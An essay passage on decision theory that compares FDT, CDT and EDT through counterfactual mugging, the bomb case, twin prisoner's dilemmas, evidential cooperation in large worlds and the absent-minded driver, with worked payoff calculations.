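Meacham's theory has much in common with FDT, but the two differ in how they link a choice to its outcomes. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) have FDT agents account for everything that implements their decision function. Meacham leaves the link open and allows both causal and evidential versions of his theory. This matters when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who reasons identically. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, updatelessness makes no difference in such games. A cohesive agent that uses the causal version therefore defects, while an FDT agent cooperates.

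A person can also misapply the instruction to do what they would have bound themselves to do. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, describes a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550 to a woman who could have got $100 off by preregistering last year. She can't remember whether she did. The best overall plan was to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50. If she joins without having preregistered, she loses $50. If the probability that she preregistered is p, joining is worth 100p − 50 dollars, so she should join only if p is at least one half. It would be a mistake to join just because joining was part of the best plan. Barnett, who defends a policy-based form of CDT, avoids this mistake by letting the policy cover only the choice the woman still has to make.

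Meacham acknowledges a similar problem. Under his theory, an alcoholic should go to a bar she enjoys even if she believes she will drink there, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. In both examples, a good plan fails because another self has not done her part, or will not. The original mugging does not have this problem, because the predictor rewards the woman for what she would do on heads and does not require her to have filled in a form or signed anything.

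### The bomb in the open box

We can test any rule that makes the heads-self pay $100 by raising the stakes. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill imagines a person who must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and she will burn slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs her $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put a bomb in Left only if it predicted that she would take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion predictions, and it left a note telling her that it had predicted Right. She is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another prediction.

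Under both CDT and EDT she should take Right, and under FDT she should take Left. MacAskill regards this as a decisive mark against FDT. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain what each act will bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. Paying the original mugger violates it too, since the heads-self knows she is choosing between losing $100 and losing nothing. The principle does not rule out paying in the symmetric game, where she is unsure what the predictor thinks she would have done on tails.

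Defenders of FDT reply that the person must judge her policy across all the branches in which it applies. Suppose the predictor simulates what she would do if she saw a bomb in Left. If her policy is to take Right, she will almost certainly find a bomb in Left and pay $100 to take Right. If her policy is to take Left, she will almost certainly find no bomb and pay nothing, but she has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of finding one and burning to death. Before the prediction is made, taking Left is the better policy unless avoiding that death is worth more than 10²⁶ dollars to her. People accept much larger risks of death to save much less than $100, for example when they cross a road to reach a cheaper shop.

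This is hard to fault as a calculation made before the prediction. If the predictor could not err, a person with the policy of taking Left would never see the bomb. But the person in MacAskill's story does see it, and for her the one chance in 10²⁴ has come up. According to the reply, she should accept a horrible death for the same reason that the heads-self was given for handing over $100. Someone who finds that reason convincing in the mugging but not here needs to explain what differs between the two cases besides the stakes and the odds.

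In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers a man who could avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under FDT he should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz objects that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises, and he thinks that which agents do better depends on how we measure success. Once the blackmailer has made his demand, followers of CDT do better. If we also count how often each kind of agent faces such demands, followers of FDT may do better. Even on that broader measure, an engineer would be wrong to build an FDT agent for a world in which someone punishes FDT agents.

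### A theory of commitment

MacAskill objects that it is unclear whether FDT is meant to assess acts, agents or decision procedures. One could think that being disposed to take Left is best but that actually taking Left is wrong. He compares this with rule-consequentialism, which judges sets of rules by their consequences but judges acts by whether they conform to the best rules, so the right act need not have the best consequences.

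The proposal to treat such theories as accounts of commitment accepts this division. Everyone agrees that it can help to bind oneself before a predictor makes its prediction. Since nobody can foresee every such case, people should make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Someone who has made this commitment pays the mugger, refuses the blackmailer and takes the box with the bomb. She does these things to keep her earlier commitment, and need not believe that any of them is rational when she does it, or that it changes the past. The hard theoretical problem is working out what the commitment covers.

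This removes one apparent contradiction. Taking Left can be a terrible choice for someone looking at a bomb even if she would have been wise to make herself into someone who takes it. It also gives people a good reason to prepare for future muggings. They can do so even after the coin toss, provided that they do not yet know how the coin landed and that the predictor will take their commitment into account.

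However, the proposal assumes that people can bind themselves merely by resolving to. DiGiovanni agrees that it might be reasonable to convince oneself of updatelessness beforehand, but he worries that people overestimate what their intentions achieve. If they could still decide otherwise, they may not be getting the benefits of a commitment. Defenders point out that people get up early because they told themselves to the night before, but accept that it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep such a resolution in front of a bomb.

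Schwarz suggests another way to produce some of the same behaviour: giving agents different desires. While following CDT, a man who would rather be ruined along with his blackmailer than submit to him can refuse to pay, and a prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own can stay silent. For a world like ours, Schwarz would design an agent that follows CDT and cares about others. To get descendants to pay the mugger in this way, a designer would have to make them care about selves who exist only in the branch that did not happen.

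The woman Nesov described has neither such desires nor a prior commitment. She could make the general commitment while the predictor waits for her answer, but by then she knows its first effect will be losing $100. To pay anyway, she has to accept that what she would have wanted before the toss gives her a reason now, which people who reject updatelessness deny.

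## Can agents cooperate by recognising a shared design if nobody bound them?

In counterfactual mugging, an agent pays to benefit a version of itself that does not exist. Copies and near-copies of one agent, by contrast, all exist, and each can gain from what the others do. But if their common ancestor never bound them to cooperate, each still needs a reason to do so, and their shared design may be the only reason available.

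The standard example is the twin prisoner's dilemma. Heighn (2022), in *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes the version from the paper that set out FDT. An agent and her twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and both know that they reason the same way from the same considerations.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
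| Agent defects | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

In other words, each player gets $1,000,000 if the other cooperates, and an extra $1,000 if she herself defects.

An agent who follows CDT defects for the same reason that an envoy who follows it refuses to help. The twin also defects, and each gets $1,000.

If she follows EDT, she treats her choice as evidence about her twin's. She cooperates if doing so raises the probability that her twin cooperates by more than a tenth of a percentage point, because that much extra chance of $1,000,000 is worth more than $1,000. Two people who know they reason alike would easily meet this threshold. If she follows FDT, she treats both choices as the output of one procedure, so she is choosing between $1,000,000 each and $1,000 each, and she cooperates.

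The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a version in which the match is exact. A deterministic AI system wants money only for itself. Someone copies it perfectly, puts the copy so far away that no signal could arrive in time, and gives both programs identical inputs. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Unless a computer malfunctions, they will do the same thing. If one writes a sentence on the whiteboard in its room, the other writes the same sentence on its own, and neither could make the boards differ even for ten million dollars.

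Carlsmith thinks this exposes a mistake in the CDT calculation. Suppose the program initially assigns a 1 per cent chance to its copy cooperating. A CDT calculation holds that probability fixed, so the expected payoff is $10,000 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting. But a program that cooperates will certainly get a million dollars, not an average of $10,000. Defecting looks better only because the calculation includes impossible outcomes in which the two programs act differently.

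This argument does not rely on commitment, and it applies after the copying as well as before. The heads-self in the mugging, by contrast, has to act from a standpoint she no longer occupies. The argument has an odd consequence for the common ancestor. Suppose the program is copied on Monday and the copies choose on Friday. If someone had kept Monday's program and ran it with the same inputs, it would make the same choice. Each copy's choice on Friday determines what Monday's program was always going to do with those inputs, though neither copy can change what that program was. Carlsmith is willing to call this a kind of control over the past.

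Under CDT, each program still defects if it is unsure which of the two it is. Each cares only about its own money, so whichever one it is, it gains $1,000 by defecting.

In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz discusses Arif Ahmed's search for realistic cases in which EDT gives obviously wrong advice. Ahmed accepts only versions of the prisoner's dilemma as realistic cases of this general kind, and Schwarz comments that neither cooperating nor defecting is obviously wrong in them. His claim is easier to accept for two prisoners who merely resemble each other than for Carlsmith's programs, because the prisoners might choose differently from each other.

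### What makes the twins cooperate

FDT departs from CDT in two ways, and it is easy to credit the wrong one with the twins' cooperation. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* separates them by adding something to the usual causal diagram. Each ordinary variable gets a second variable for the mechanism that determines how it behaves. For an agent's decision, the mechanism is her decision rule. Let D be her decision, R the rule behind it, O what she has observed and U the value of the outcome. The three theories then tell her to maximize different quantities:

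- EDT: E[U | D = d, O = o]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), O = o]
- FDT: E[U | do(R = r)]

In CDT, the "do" marks an intervention, which sets the act directly and cuts its links to its causes. Without the "do", the agent asks what she should expect on learning that D = d.

The FDT formula has the agent choose a rule and leaves out what she has observed, which makes her updateless. FDT also differs from CDT in what it means to intervene on R. The twins run the same source code, and FDT uses a logical reading, on which changing R means changing how that code compiles everywhere, including on the twin's machine. On a physical reading, it would mean changing how the code compiles on one machine only.

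An agent can be updateless without adopting the logical reading, and vice versa. The paper compares all the combinations on the twin prisoner's dilemma and on a transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can see into both boxes. One box holds $1,000. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has put $1 million in the other only if it predicted that she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. Before the prediction, someone who would take both boxes can expect about $11,000, and someone who would leave the $1,000 about $990,000.

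| Theory | On seeing the million | Against a twin |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Takes both boxes | Cooperates |
| CDT | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| Updateful FDT | Takes both boxes | Cooperates |
| Updateless EDT | Takes one box | Cooperates |
| Updateless CDT | Takes one box | Defects |
| FDT | Takes one box | Cooperates |

With the boxes, an updateless follower of CDT will leave behind $1,000 that she can see, because her choice there depends only on whether she updates. She will still defect against her twin, a copy of herself, because that choice depends only on how she connects it to the twin's.

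The paper explains why updatelessness makes no difference against a twin in any normal-form game. In normal form, each player makes a single choice that does not depend on anything she observes. There is no observation for an updateful player to take into account or for an updateless player to set aside, so choosing a rule amounts to choosing an act.

So making programs updateless does not by itself make them cooperate with each other. But updatelessness does matter when the players learn something before they choose. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, gives an example based on a game by Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each post a card marked C or D, without consulting one another. A player who sends C gives every other player $2, while one who sends D gives herself $5. They get $38 each if all send C and $5 each if all send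 D.

One player is about to post a C when the postal worker, whose predictions are almost always right, tells her that 18 of the other 19 will send D. If she is updateful and follows EDT, she switches to D, because her own choice now tells her almost nothing new about the others. But the postal worker tells everyone his predictions, and the others defect for the same reason. If they had all been updateless and followed EDT, they would have sent C whatever he said, and he could not have truthfully predicted that most of them would defect.

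### How alike do they have to be?

Descendants seldom remain exact copies. Carlsmith considers copies with small copying errors or hats of different colours, and thinks that they should still cooperate if their choices remain strongly enough correlated. Oesterheld imagines near-copies who differ in one childhood memory or in basketball skill, or who read the same letter in different fonts. Such differences hardly weaken the correlation, because they do not affect how the copies reason about the choice.

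The similarity that matters is in the players' reasons. If a player cooperates because the others think as she does, her choice is evidence about people who find that reason persuasive, but not about 19 people who make fun of it. A player named Dennis also can't do better by deciding that everyone should cooperate except Dennis. He makes the exception because he wants more money, and every other player has the same motive to exempt herself.

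Under EDT, then, how alike the players must be to cooperate depends on the payoffs. In the twin game, cooperating has to raise the probability that the other cooperates by a tenth of a percentage point. The two envoys, who each give up 2 units to provide 5, need an increase of 40 percentage points. With twenty players and Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating has to raise the probability for each of the others by about 13 points.

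It is harder to say what FDT requires. The forum post *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* asks whether changing one's own algorithm would also change that of a brother, or of the next version of the same AI model. An algorithm's output is a mathematical fact, so a world in which it had a different output is mathematically impossible. The post argues that the question of what else would differ in that world has no answer. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* acknowledges a related gap. Experimenters could estimate the effects a CDT agent needs to know by randomly assigning acts to similar agents, but nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to find out what a logical intervention would do.

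A commenter under the forum post replies with an example of twins, one in a red room and one in a blue room. Their programs are written in languages that are identical except that capital and small letters are swapped. The twin in the red room supposes that her program outputs "cooperate" and considers the full record of that computation. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the record gives another valid computation, so the same program would cooperate in the blue room. Translating the program into the other language does not change what it does, so her twin cooperates too. By the same reasoning, if she defects, her twin defects.

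This answer works well for differences that can be translated away exactly. It does not help if one twin takes a shortcut in her reasoning that the other doesn't, and most real differences between descendants are probably more like that.

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, a post by a LessWrong user called SMK, argues that near-copies cooperate much more reliably if they use conditional probabilities than if they use logical counterfactuals. An agent who uses conditional probabilities asks what to expect on learning that her procedure gives a certain output. An agent who uses logical counterfactuals asks what would follow from setting that output. The argument assumes that both agents are trying to follow the same ideal updateless theory, and it goes as follows:

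1. Think of the ideal theory as a huge table that lists an action for every situation. If two agents both follow it perfectly, a single table determines what both of them do, and an intervention on it changes both.
2. Real agents can only approximate the table. They have limited computing power, so they sample possible outcomes and use rules of thumb, and they will not all do this in the same way.
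3. Each agent therefore has a table of her own. Both tables derive from the ideal one, but neither derives from the other.
4. An intervention on one agent's table does not travel back up to the ideal table and down to the other agent's. By logical counterfactuals, the other agent's act stays as it was, so defecting is better.
5. Learning what one agent's table contains is still evidence about the ideal table, and so about the other agent's. By conditional probabilities, cooperating is better if the tables are similar enough.

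The two methods can assign very different values to the same choice, as an invented example shows. Suppose each agent thinks it equally likely that the ideal table lists "cooperate" or "defect" for the twin game, and each reproduces the ideal entry with probability 0.9, independently of the other. If one agent cooperates, the probability that the other does too is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. If one defects, the probability that the other cooperates is 18 per cent. Under conditional probabilities, cooperating is therefore worth $820,000 and defecting $181,000. Under logical counterfactuals, the other agent cooperates with probability 50 per cent either way, so cooperating is worth $500,000 and defecting $501,000.

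The advantage of conditional probabilities depends on what the agents know. Suppose one of them becomes certain that the ideal table lists "cooperate". She then expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever she does, so her choice is no longer evidence about the other's, and defecting is worth $1,000 more even when she uses conditional probabilities. SMK allows for this by requiring that nothing else the agent knows stops her choice from being evidence about the other's. To keep cooperating, she would have to remain unsure of the ideal entry or set aside what she knew about it, as an updateless agent might.

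Logical counterfactuals may also do better than the argument suggests. Two agents might happen to use exactly the same approximation, and then one agent's choice would determine the other's. SMK thinks there are too many possible approximations for this to be likely enough. But with the payoffs in the twin game, a probability of just over one in a thousand would make cooperating worthwhile, although the envoys would need a probability of more than 40 per cent.

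Alternatively, both agents might follow the ideal theory perfectly on easy problems, perhaps including the prisoner's dilemma, and approximate it only on hard ones. SMK replies that they would then have to agree exactly on which problems count as easy. On this view, any difference between their lists of easy problems breaks the link between the agents on every problem. But an agent could instead ask whether she and her counterpart work out the answer to this one problem in the same way, and she would probably find a shared procedure more often.

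The agents may also be in different positions, as the envoys are. An agent who intervenes only on what she does in her own position leaves the other's act unchanged, even if both follow the ideal theory perfectly. SMK suggests that each should be updateless about which position she occupies. Both envoys would then face the same choice between whole policies, such as helping the prisoners if in the north and finding grain if in the south. Here updatelessness does help counterparts cooperate, although they still need the logical link between them.

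Conditional probabilities do not guarantee cooperation. Agents that start from slightly different principles and develop separately may be only weakly correlated, and some may reason too poorly to take the correlation into account. SMK assumes that a reasonable theory should lead agents to cooperate with similar opponents, and does not claim to have a neutral measure of which theory performs better.

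### A contract made of what both parties know

Vladimir Nesov, who posed counterfactual mugging, suggests that two complicated agents can coordinate without first establishing that they run the same procedure. They can both follow a much simpler procedure built from what they already know about each other, which he calls a shared contract, or an adjudicator. Each agent gives it some influence over her actions, and it computes what each should do in her own situation. Its conclusions are the same whichever agent consults it, just as 23 + 17 is 40 whoever does the sum.

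The envoys without envelopes could cooperate this way. Both know who sent them, what the two missions are, what a helper gives up, and what the help achieves. An adjudicator who knew only this, and nothing about their characters or what had happened to them on the road, would tell each of them to help. In this case the common ancestor is useful mainly as a source of common knowledge.

Nesov says that the agents must decide how much influence to give the contract before they look at its conclusions, though they can take its general character into account. If the northern envoy followed the contract only when it matched what he already wanted to do, it would add nothing, and the southern envoy could not count on him. The influence can be narrow, and Nesov compares contracts to laws, social norms and moral principles, which coordinate many people by governing a small part of what each person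 does.

When people can talk, they can write such a contract down. Otherwise each has to find it independently. Nesov thinks that agents might do this by giving weight to many simple computations that others are also likely to consider.

Another forum user challenged him with this case. Late in its history, a civilisation is splitting into regions that can no longer affect each other. You learn that one region, which split off before you were born, contains a reliable predictor that will donate $1 million to charity if you burn $1,000, and only $1,000 if you don't. Given that you care about charity, should you burn the money?

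Burning the money has no effect on the other region, so a follower of CDT keeps it. Nesov says you should burn it. He treats the predictor's existence and your knowledge of it as the contract. From these facts, you can conclude that burning the money leads to the better result, and the predictor can conclude that it should donate the million. Nesov concedes that the idea of a contract adds little here. He thinks it is more useful when the contract has to examine a situation and work out what to do, as people do when they apply a legal contract.

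His critic's main objection is that the case assumes away the hard part, which is telling whether the other party will keep to the contract. In reality, that party would be a huge and complicated agent, and you could not tell whether you were wasting your money. Agents in separate regions cannot inspect an offer, watch what the other side does and stop if it cheats, as people who deal with each other directly can. The critic suggests that one might look for commitments a large agent made in the past, when it was small enough to understand. But this would reward very early commitments, made when an agent knows little.

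Nesov answers that your part is only to follow the contract. The contract itself has to work out whether others follow it, without using facts about your particular situation. It doesn't need to understand one particular giant agent, because it can consider a whole class of possible participants and check, for instance, whether the class is large enough to make the arrangement worthwhile. The critic found this too abstract to settle the matter.

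The objection survives in a weaker form. Someone still has to estimate how likely the other party is to comply, and making the estimate part of the contract does not provide the evidence for it. But in the charity case the estimate need not be high. If the predictor might donate just $1,000 whatever you do, burning your money is still worthwhile as long as the predictor has more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of behaving as described. This assumes that you would otherwise have given your $1,000 to charity, and that no other region has a predictor that rewards people for keeping their money. If the possible gain were only two or three times the cost, you would need much better evidence.

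### Partners with no common ancestor

Oesterheld applies the reasoning from Hofstadter's game to agents who may have no common origin. If the universe is very large, or there are many universes, it probably contains many agents who think about such problems much as we do. Some will have different goals from ours and will be able to advance ours with little effort, while we can advance theirs. If we take their values into account, that is evidence that they take ours into account. Oesterheld calls this multiverse-wide superrationality, and others now call it evidential cooperation in large worlds.

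His argument relies on there being many agents similar to us. Suppose that our cooperating makes each correlated agent only 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate. If there are a billion such agents, we can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate. The argument holds even if 99.99 per cent of all agents are uncorrelated with us, provided that enough correlated ones remain. The partners also do not need to repay each other directly. One agent may help a second who can only help a third, and still gain because someone else can help the first.

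Oesterheld describes the correlation between the agents' decisions as logical, unlike the correlation between a habit and a disease caused by the same gene. If one agent's decision algorithm leads to cooperation, every other implementation of that algorithm cooperates too, however it came about. Two agents could inherit similar algorithms from a shared ancestor or arrive at them independently.

Without an ancestor to set their policies, agents that recognise a shared design still have to guess about their partners, as strangers in acausal trade do. They can also help only partners who care about what happens in distant places. They could help someone who wants more art to exist anywhere, but not someone who wants only to eat ice cream herself.

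Oesterheld doubts that this kind of reasoning often matters between people on Earth. There are fewer of them, they usually meet more than once, and they tend to have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. In one prisoner's dilemma experiment he mentions, 97 per cent of players defected when they learned that the other player had defected, and 84 per cent when they learned that the other had cooperated, but only 63 per cent defected when they did not know. One would expect this if some people treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's, because knowing the other's choice makes that evidence worthless. But the usual explanation is that the players were irrational, and Oesterheld leans towards thinking that people have no strong instinct for acausal reasoning.

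A follower of CDT can arrange some of this cooperation if she acts early enough. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a woman learns that she will play the donation game tomorrow against copies of herself that someone will make tonight. She does not care about the copies' money, and if she does nothing, she and the copies will all defect. If she commits herself to cooperating today, the copies will inherit the commitment, so she has a good causal reason to do it. Oesterheld imagines her using a book on self-hypnosis.

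Oesterheld extends this to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the world constantly splits into branches. If that interpretation is right, near-copies of each person appear all the time. A follower of CDT who can bind herself could commit now to cooperating with her future selves in different branches, and her commitment would help cause what each of them does. The selves would benefit only if they care about what happens in other branches, and they would need the commitment only if they came to want different things or had to coordinate on a shared goal.

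She can arrange cooperation only among her own future descendants. Nothing she does now will affect the choices of strangers in distant parts of the universe, or of selves in branches that split off before she made the commitment. If agents have already separated, or never had a common ancestor, their likeness gives them a reason to cooperate only if CDT is mistaken.

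## Can selves at different times recover the plan they would have chosen at the start?

A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a road with two exits. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second takes him home and is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look alike, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced this absent-minded driver in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*.

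The man in the bar is the common ancestor of the drivers at the two exits. The drivers have less to disagree about than the two selves in counterfactual mugging. Both drivers want exactly what the man in the bar wanted, and he knew he would reach an exit.

Suppose first that he cannot randomize. Then whichever plan he expects to follow, he will want to depart from it. If he always leaves he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1, so he plans to continue. When he reaches an exit expecting to follow this plan, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one. Leaving would be worth 2 on average and continuing only 1, so he wants to leave. But he would reason the same way at the first exit, where leaving gets him 0. If he instead expected always to leave, he would know he was at the first exit. He would then want to continue, because he would leave at the second exit and collect 4.

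Suppose instead that he continues with probability p at any exit he reaches. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and drives past both exits with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* concludes that the driver should continue with probability 2/3, for an average payoff of 4/3.

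### Working it out at an exit

The driver can check this plan at an exit. If he follows it, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so three of every five arrivals are at the first. He therefore gives the first exit a probability of 3/5, or 1/(1 + p) in general. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* calls this way of assigning probability Generalised Thirding. It divides the chance of reaching each place by the expected number of visits to all the places the agent can't tell apart, which here is 1 + p.

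He then holds his conduct at the other exit fixed and compares his two acts:

- If he is at the first exit, leaving gets him 0. Continuing takes him to the second, where he leaves one time in three and gets 4, and otherwise gets 1, for an average of 2.
- If he is at the second exit, leaving gets him 4 and continuing gets him 1.

Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, and leaving is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6, so he has no reason to deviate from the plan.

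This happens because the man in the bar and the driver at an exit add up the same effects. When the man in the bar considers raising p slightly, he weights the effect at each exit by his probability of getting there. The driver uses the same weights, then divides the total by 1 + p. For any p, continuing is therefore worth (4 − 6p)/(1 + p) more to the driver than leaving, and the numerator is the slope of the plan's value. At the best plan, the total is zero for both of them.

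The agreement is limited because the comparison leaves the driver indifferent, with no more reason to follow the plan than to depart from it. If he treated his indifference as permission to leave every time, he would get 0. To recover the plan, he has to look for a value of p that he could expect to follow without wanting to change it, and the only such value is 2/3.

The driver also values the trip less in the bar, where he would give it up for 4/3, than at an exit, where he would want 1.6. Trips that continue past the first exit have a higher average payoff, and they count double if he weights trips by arrivals, because they contain two arrivals instead of one. In the bar, the chance that the trip will end at the first exit is 1/3. At an exit, the chance that he is on such a trip is only 1/5. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) remark in *The Forgetful Passenger* that absent-mindedness can change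 probabilities even when no new information arrives.

### What does the driver control?

The calculation treats the driver as choosing only what he does at the exit he has reached. Aumann, Hart and Perry defended this in a longer reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), which argues that planning and acting involve different considerations but no paradox. On their view, the driver at one exit cannot determine what he does at the other, though he knows the same reasoning applies at both, and he can coordinate his choices at the two exits only before he sets off.

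Piccione and Rubinstein were not convinced. Their reply to the critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), asks why a driver should assume that changing his mind now has no bearing on what he will do at the next exit, where he will face identical circumstances. Suppose he can choose a new probability p of continuing, to use from now on. If he still believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first exit, his best choice is p = 1/3, which appears to be worth 1.8 instead of 1.6. The only plan he would never want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, and judged from the bar, that plan is worth only about 1.19.

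In one test, a driver runs a program that computes the rational plan. He can then press Y to carry out its answer, or N to replace it with a program that continues with some other probability. It seems that a rational driver should always press Y. But if the answer was to continue with probability 2/3, and he believes he pressed Y at any earlier exit, he expects to gain by switching to any program that continues with a probability between 0 and 2/3.

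The temptation depends on that belief about the earlier exit. If switching to 1/3 is right now, it was also right at the first exit, so a driver who switches whenever he can is following the plan of continuing with probability 1/3. That plan's expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is 1. His apparent gain comes from imagining that he safely passed the first exit under the old plan and then changed his mind.

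He could go further and treat his choice as settling what he does at every exit, including any he has already passed, as a follower of EDT might. He must then stop weighting by arrivals, because otherwise he would count long trips twice. He can instead keep the probability he gave each complete trip in the bar and divide it equally among the exits on that trip. The table shows the results of the different combinations.

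| Probability of being at the first exit | Conduct he takes himself to choose | Chance of continuing he settles on | Value from the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| By arrivals, 1/(1 + p) | This exit | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Always 1/2 | This exit | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| By trips, 1 − p/2 | This exit | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| By arrivals | This exit and any later one | 0.44 | 1.19 |
| By arrivals | Every exit | 0.53 | 1.28 |
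| By trips | Every exit | 0.67 | 1.33 |

The driver recovers the best plan in two of the rows. So he can't work out the right probability separately from what he controls, because an error in one can cancel or compound an error in the other.

Other replies arrived at 2/3 by changing the problem. Itzhak Gilboa replaced the driver with two agents who are equally likely to act first and who take each other's behaviour as given. The only equilibrium in which both behave alike is the best plan. But the game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues, for an average payoff of 2. The driver can't achieve that because he doesn't know which agent to be. Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that anyone would see the drive as such a game. They conclude that the driver's problem has several reasonable analyses, depending on details that the usual model leaves out.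 For example, a person may forget a long report but remember the conclusion he drew from it, in which case his earlier self does control what he does later.

### Predictors and twins

For agents who forget, the agreement holds well beyond this example. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that when all the decision points belong to the same agent, any policy that is best ex ante is also ratifiable for a follower of CDT who assigns probability by arrivals, meaning that if she expects to follow the policy, she sees no gain in departing from it. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) extends the idea to a game in which a person who has lost track of time considers offers. The game has the same equilibria whether she commits at the start to a probability of accepting or decides when an offer comes.

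Cooper and colleagues ask whether this could also work for problems about predictors, where CDT usually departs from the best policy. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might work by simulating the agent, in which case she can't rule out being the simulation. Suppose she thinks there is a one-half chance that she is. If she is the simulation, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it, and if she is real, it costs her $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by $499,500 on average, so a follower of CDT who cares about the real agent's winnings takes one.

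The same idea would let a follower of CDT pay in counterfactual mugging. When the predictor asks for $100, for all she knows, either the coin landed heads and she is real, or it landed tails and she is a simulation whose choice decides whether the real woman receives $1,000. At even odds, the expected value of paying is $450, the same as before the toss. But this changes the problem, because she no longer knows that the coin landed heads.

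A predictor who runs one exact simulation is a simple case. To see whether the method generalizes, Cooper and colleagues return to Theodora, the forgetful prisoner who wakes twice and decides each time whether to testify against her twin, Dorothea. This time Dorothea is the one choosing. She scores 3 if neither twin testifies, 5 if only she does, 2 if both do and 0 if only Theodora does. If she stays silent with probability p, she expects Theodora to stay silent at each waking with probability

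1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave exactly this way if, at each waking, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and copied the majority with probability 5/6. Two wakings make six simulations, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation and 1/7 to being the real Dorothea. With those beliefs, a follower of CDT can keep to the best policy, which is to stay silent about 88 per cent of the time.

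An exact model of this kind exists only when the other party's behaviour is a polynomial in the agent's probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients. In a second version of the story, Theodora's chance of staying silent at each waking involves a square root, which no finite number of simulations can reproduce. To cover such cases, Cooper and colleagues define a more general rule that assigns probability to being each party according to how strongly that party's behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's policy. Under this rule, Dorothea gives 1/6 to being herself and 5/6 to being Theodora at one of her wakings, and she stays silent, which is again the best policy. They prove that the rule makes the best policy ratifiable whenever the other party's behaviour is a differentiable function of the agent's policy, meaning that it has no jumps or kinks.

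When the relationship has jumps, the method can fail. In an invented example, a predictor gives $1,000,000 to anyone who chooses left with a probability of exactly one half, and choosing left also pays $1. The best policy is to toss a fair coin. But an agent who expects to toss one would rather go left for the extra dollar, unless she thinks going right would make the predictor more likely to pay. Even if some belief about where she is could exactly offset the dollar, the same belief would not offset $2. Cooper and colleagues do not let beliefs about one's location depend on the stakes, and they prove that in some problems with jumps no reasonable theory of such beliefs makes the best policy ratifiable. They also need the other parties to randomize independently each time they act.

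These theorems show that CDT and the best policy can be made compatible, but they are a poor guide to what Dorothea should believe. She may see that her shoes are a different colour from Theodora's, yet under this method she would think she is probably Theodora, or a simulation in Theodora's head. Many different sets of probabilities make the same policies ratifiable, which suggests that the probabilities track Dorothea's influence rather than provide evidence about who she is.

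### When the selves settle on a worse plan

A policy can be ratifiable without being the best. In the first version of Dorothea's problem, the best policy is to stay silent 88 per cent of the time, which scores about 2.19 on average. Always testifying is also ratifiable, but it scores 2.08. Staying silent about 36 per cent of the time is ratifiable too, even though it scores 1.68 and is the worst policy she could follow. The slope of her average score is zero there, as it is at a maximum, so no single change of act looks like an improvement.

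A variant of the driver's problem shows how this can happen to someone who makes no mistakes. Let the first exit be worth 1, the second 0, and driving past both 3. When planning in the bar, the driver would choose to continue every time. But suppose that on the road he expects himself to leave at any exit he sees. He then concludes that he is at the first exit, because he would never have driven past it. If he continues, he expects to leave at the second and get 0, so he leaves now and gets 1. His expectation is correct, and changing his choice at this exit alone would not help him. If he expected himself to continue, he would continue and get 3.

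The driver can't solve this problem by reasoning backwards from the end of the road. If he could recognize the second exit, he would drive past it to get 3 instead of 0. Knowing this at the first exit, he would continue there too. But the exits look alike, so when he reaches the second, he doesn't know that he already continued at the first.

People with ordinary memories can get into a similar position. Suppose a student's revision is useful only if she does it on all five evenings before an exam. If she expects to give up tomorrow, she has no reason to start tonight. Unlike the driver, she can work backwards from the last evening. On the fifth evening, having done the other four, she would clearly finish, so on the fourth she should expect to finish, and so on back to the first. Her distrust lasts only if she doubts that her later selves will reason this way, which is a fairly ordinary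 doubt to have about oneself.

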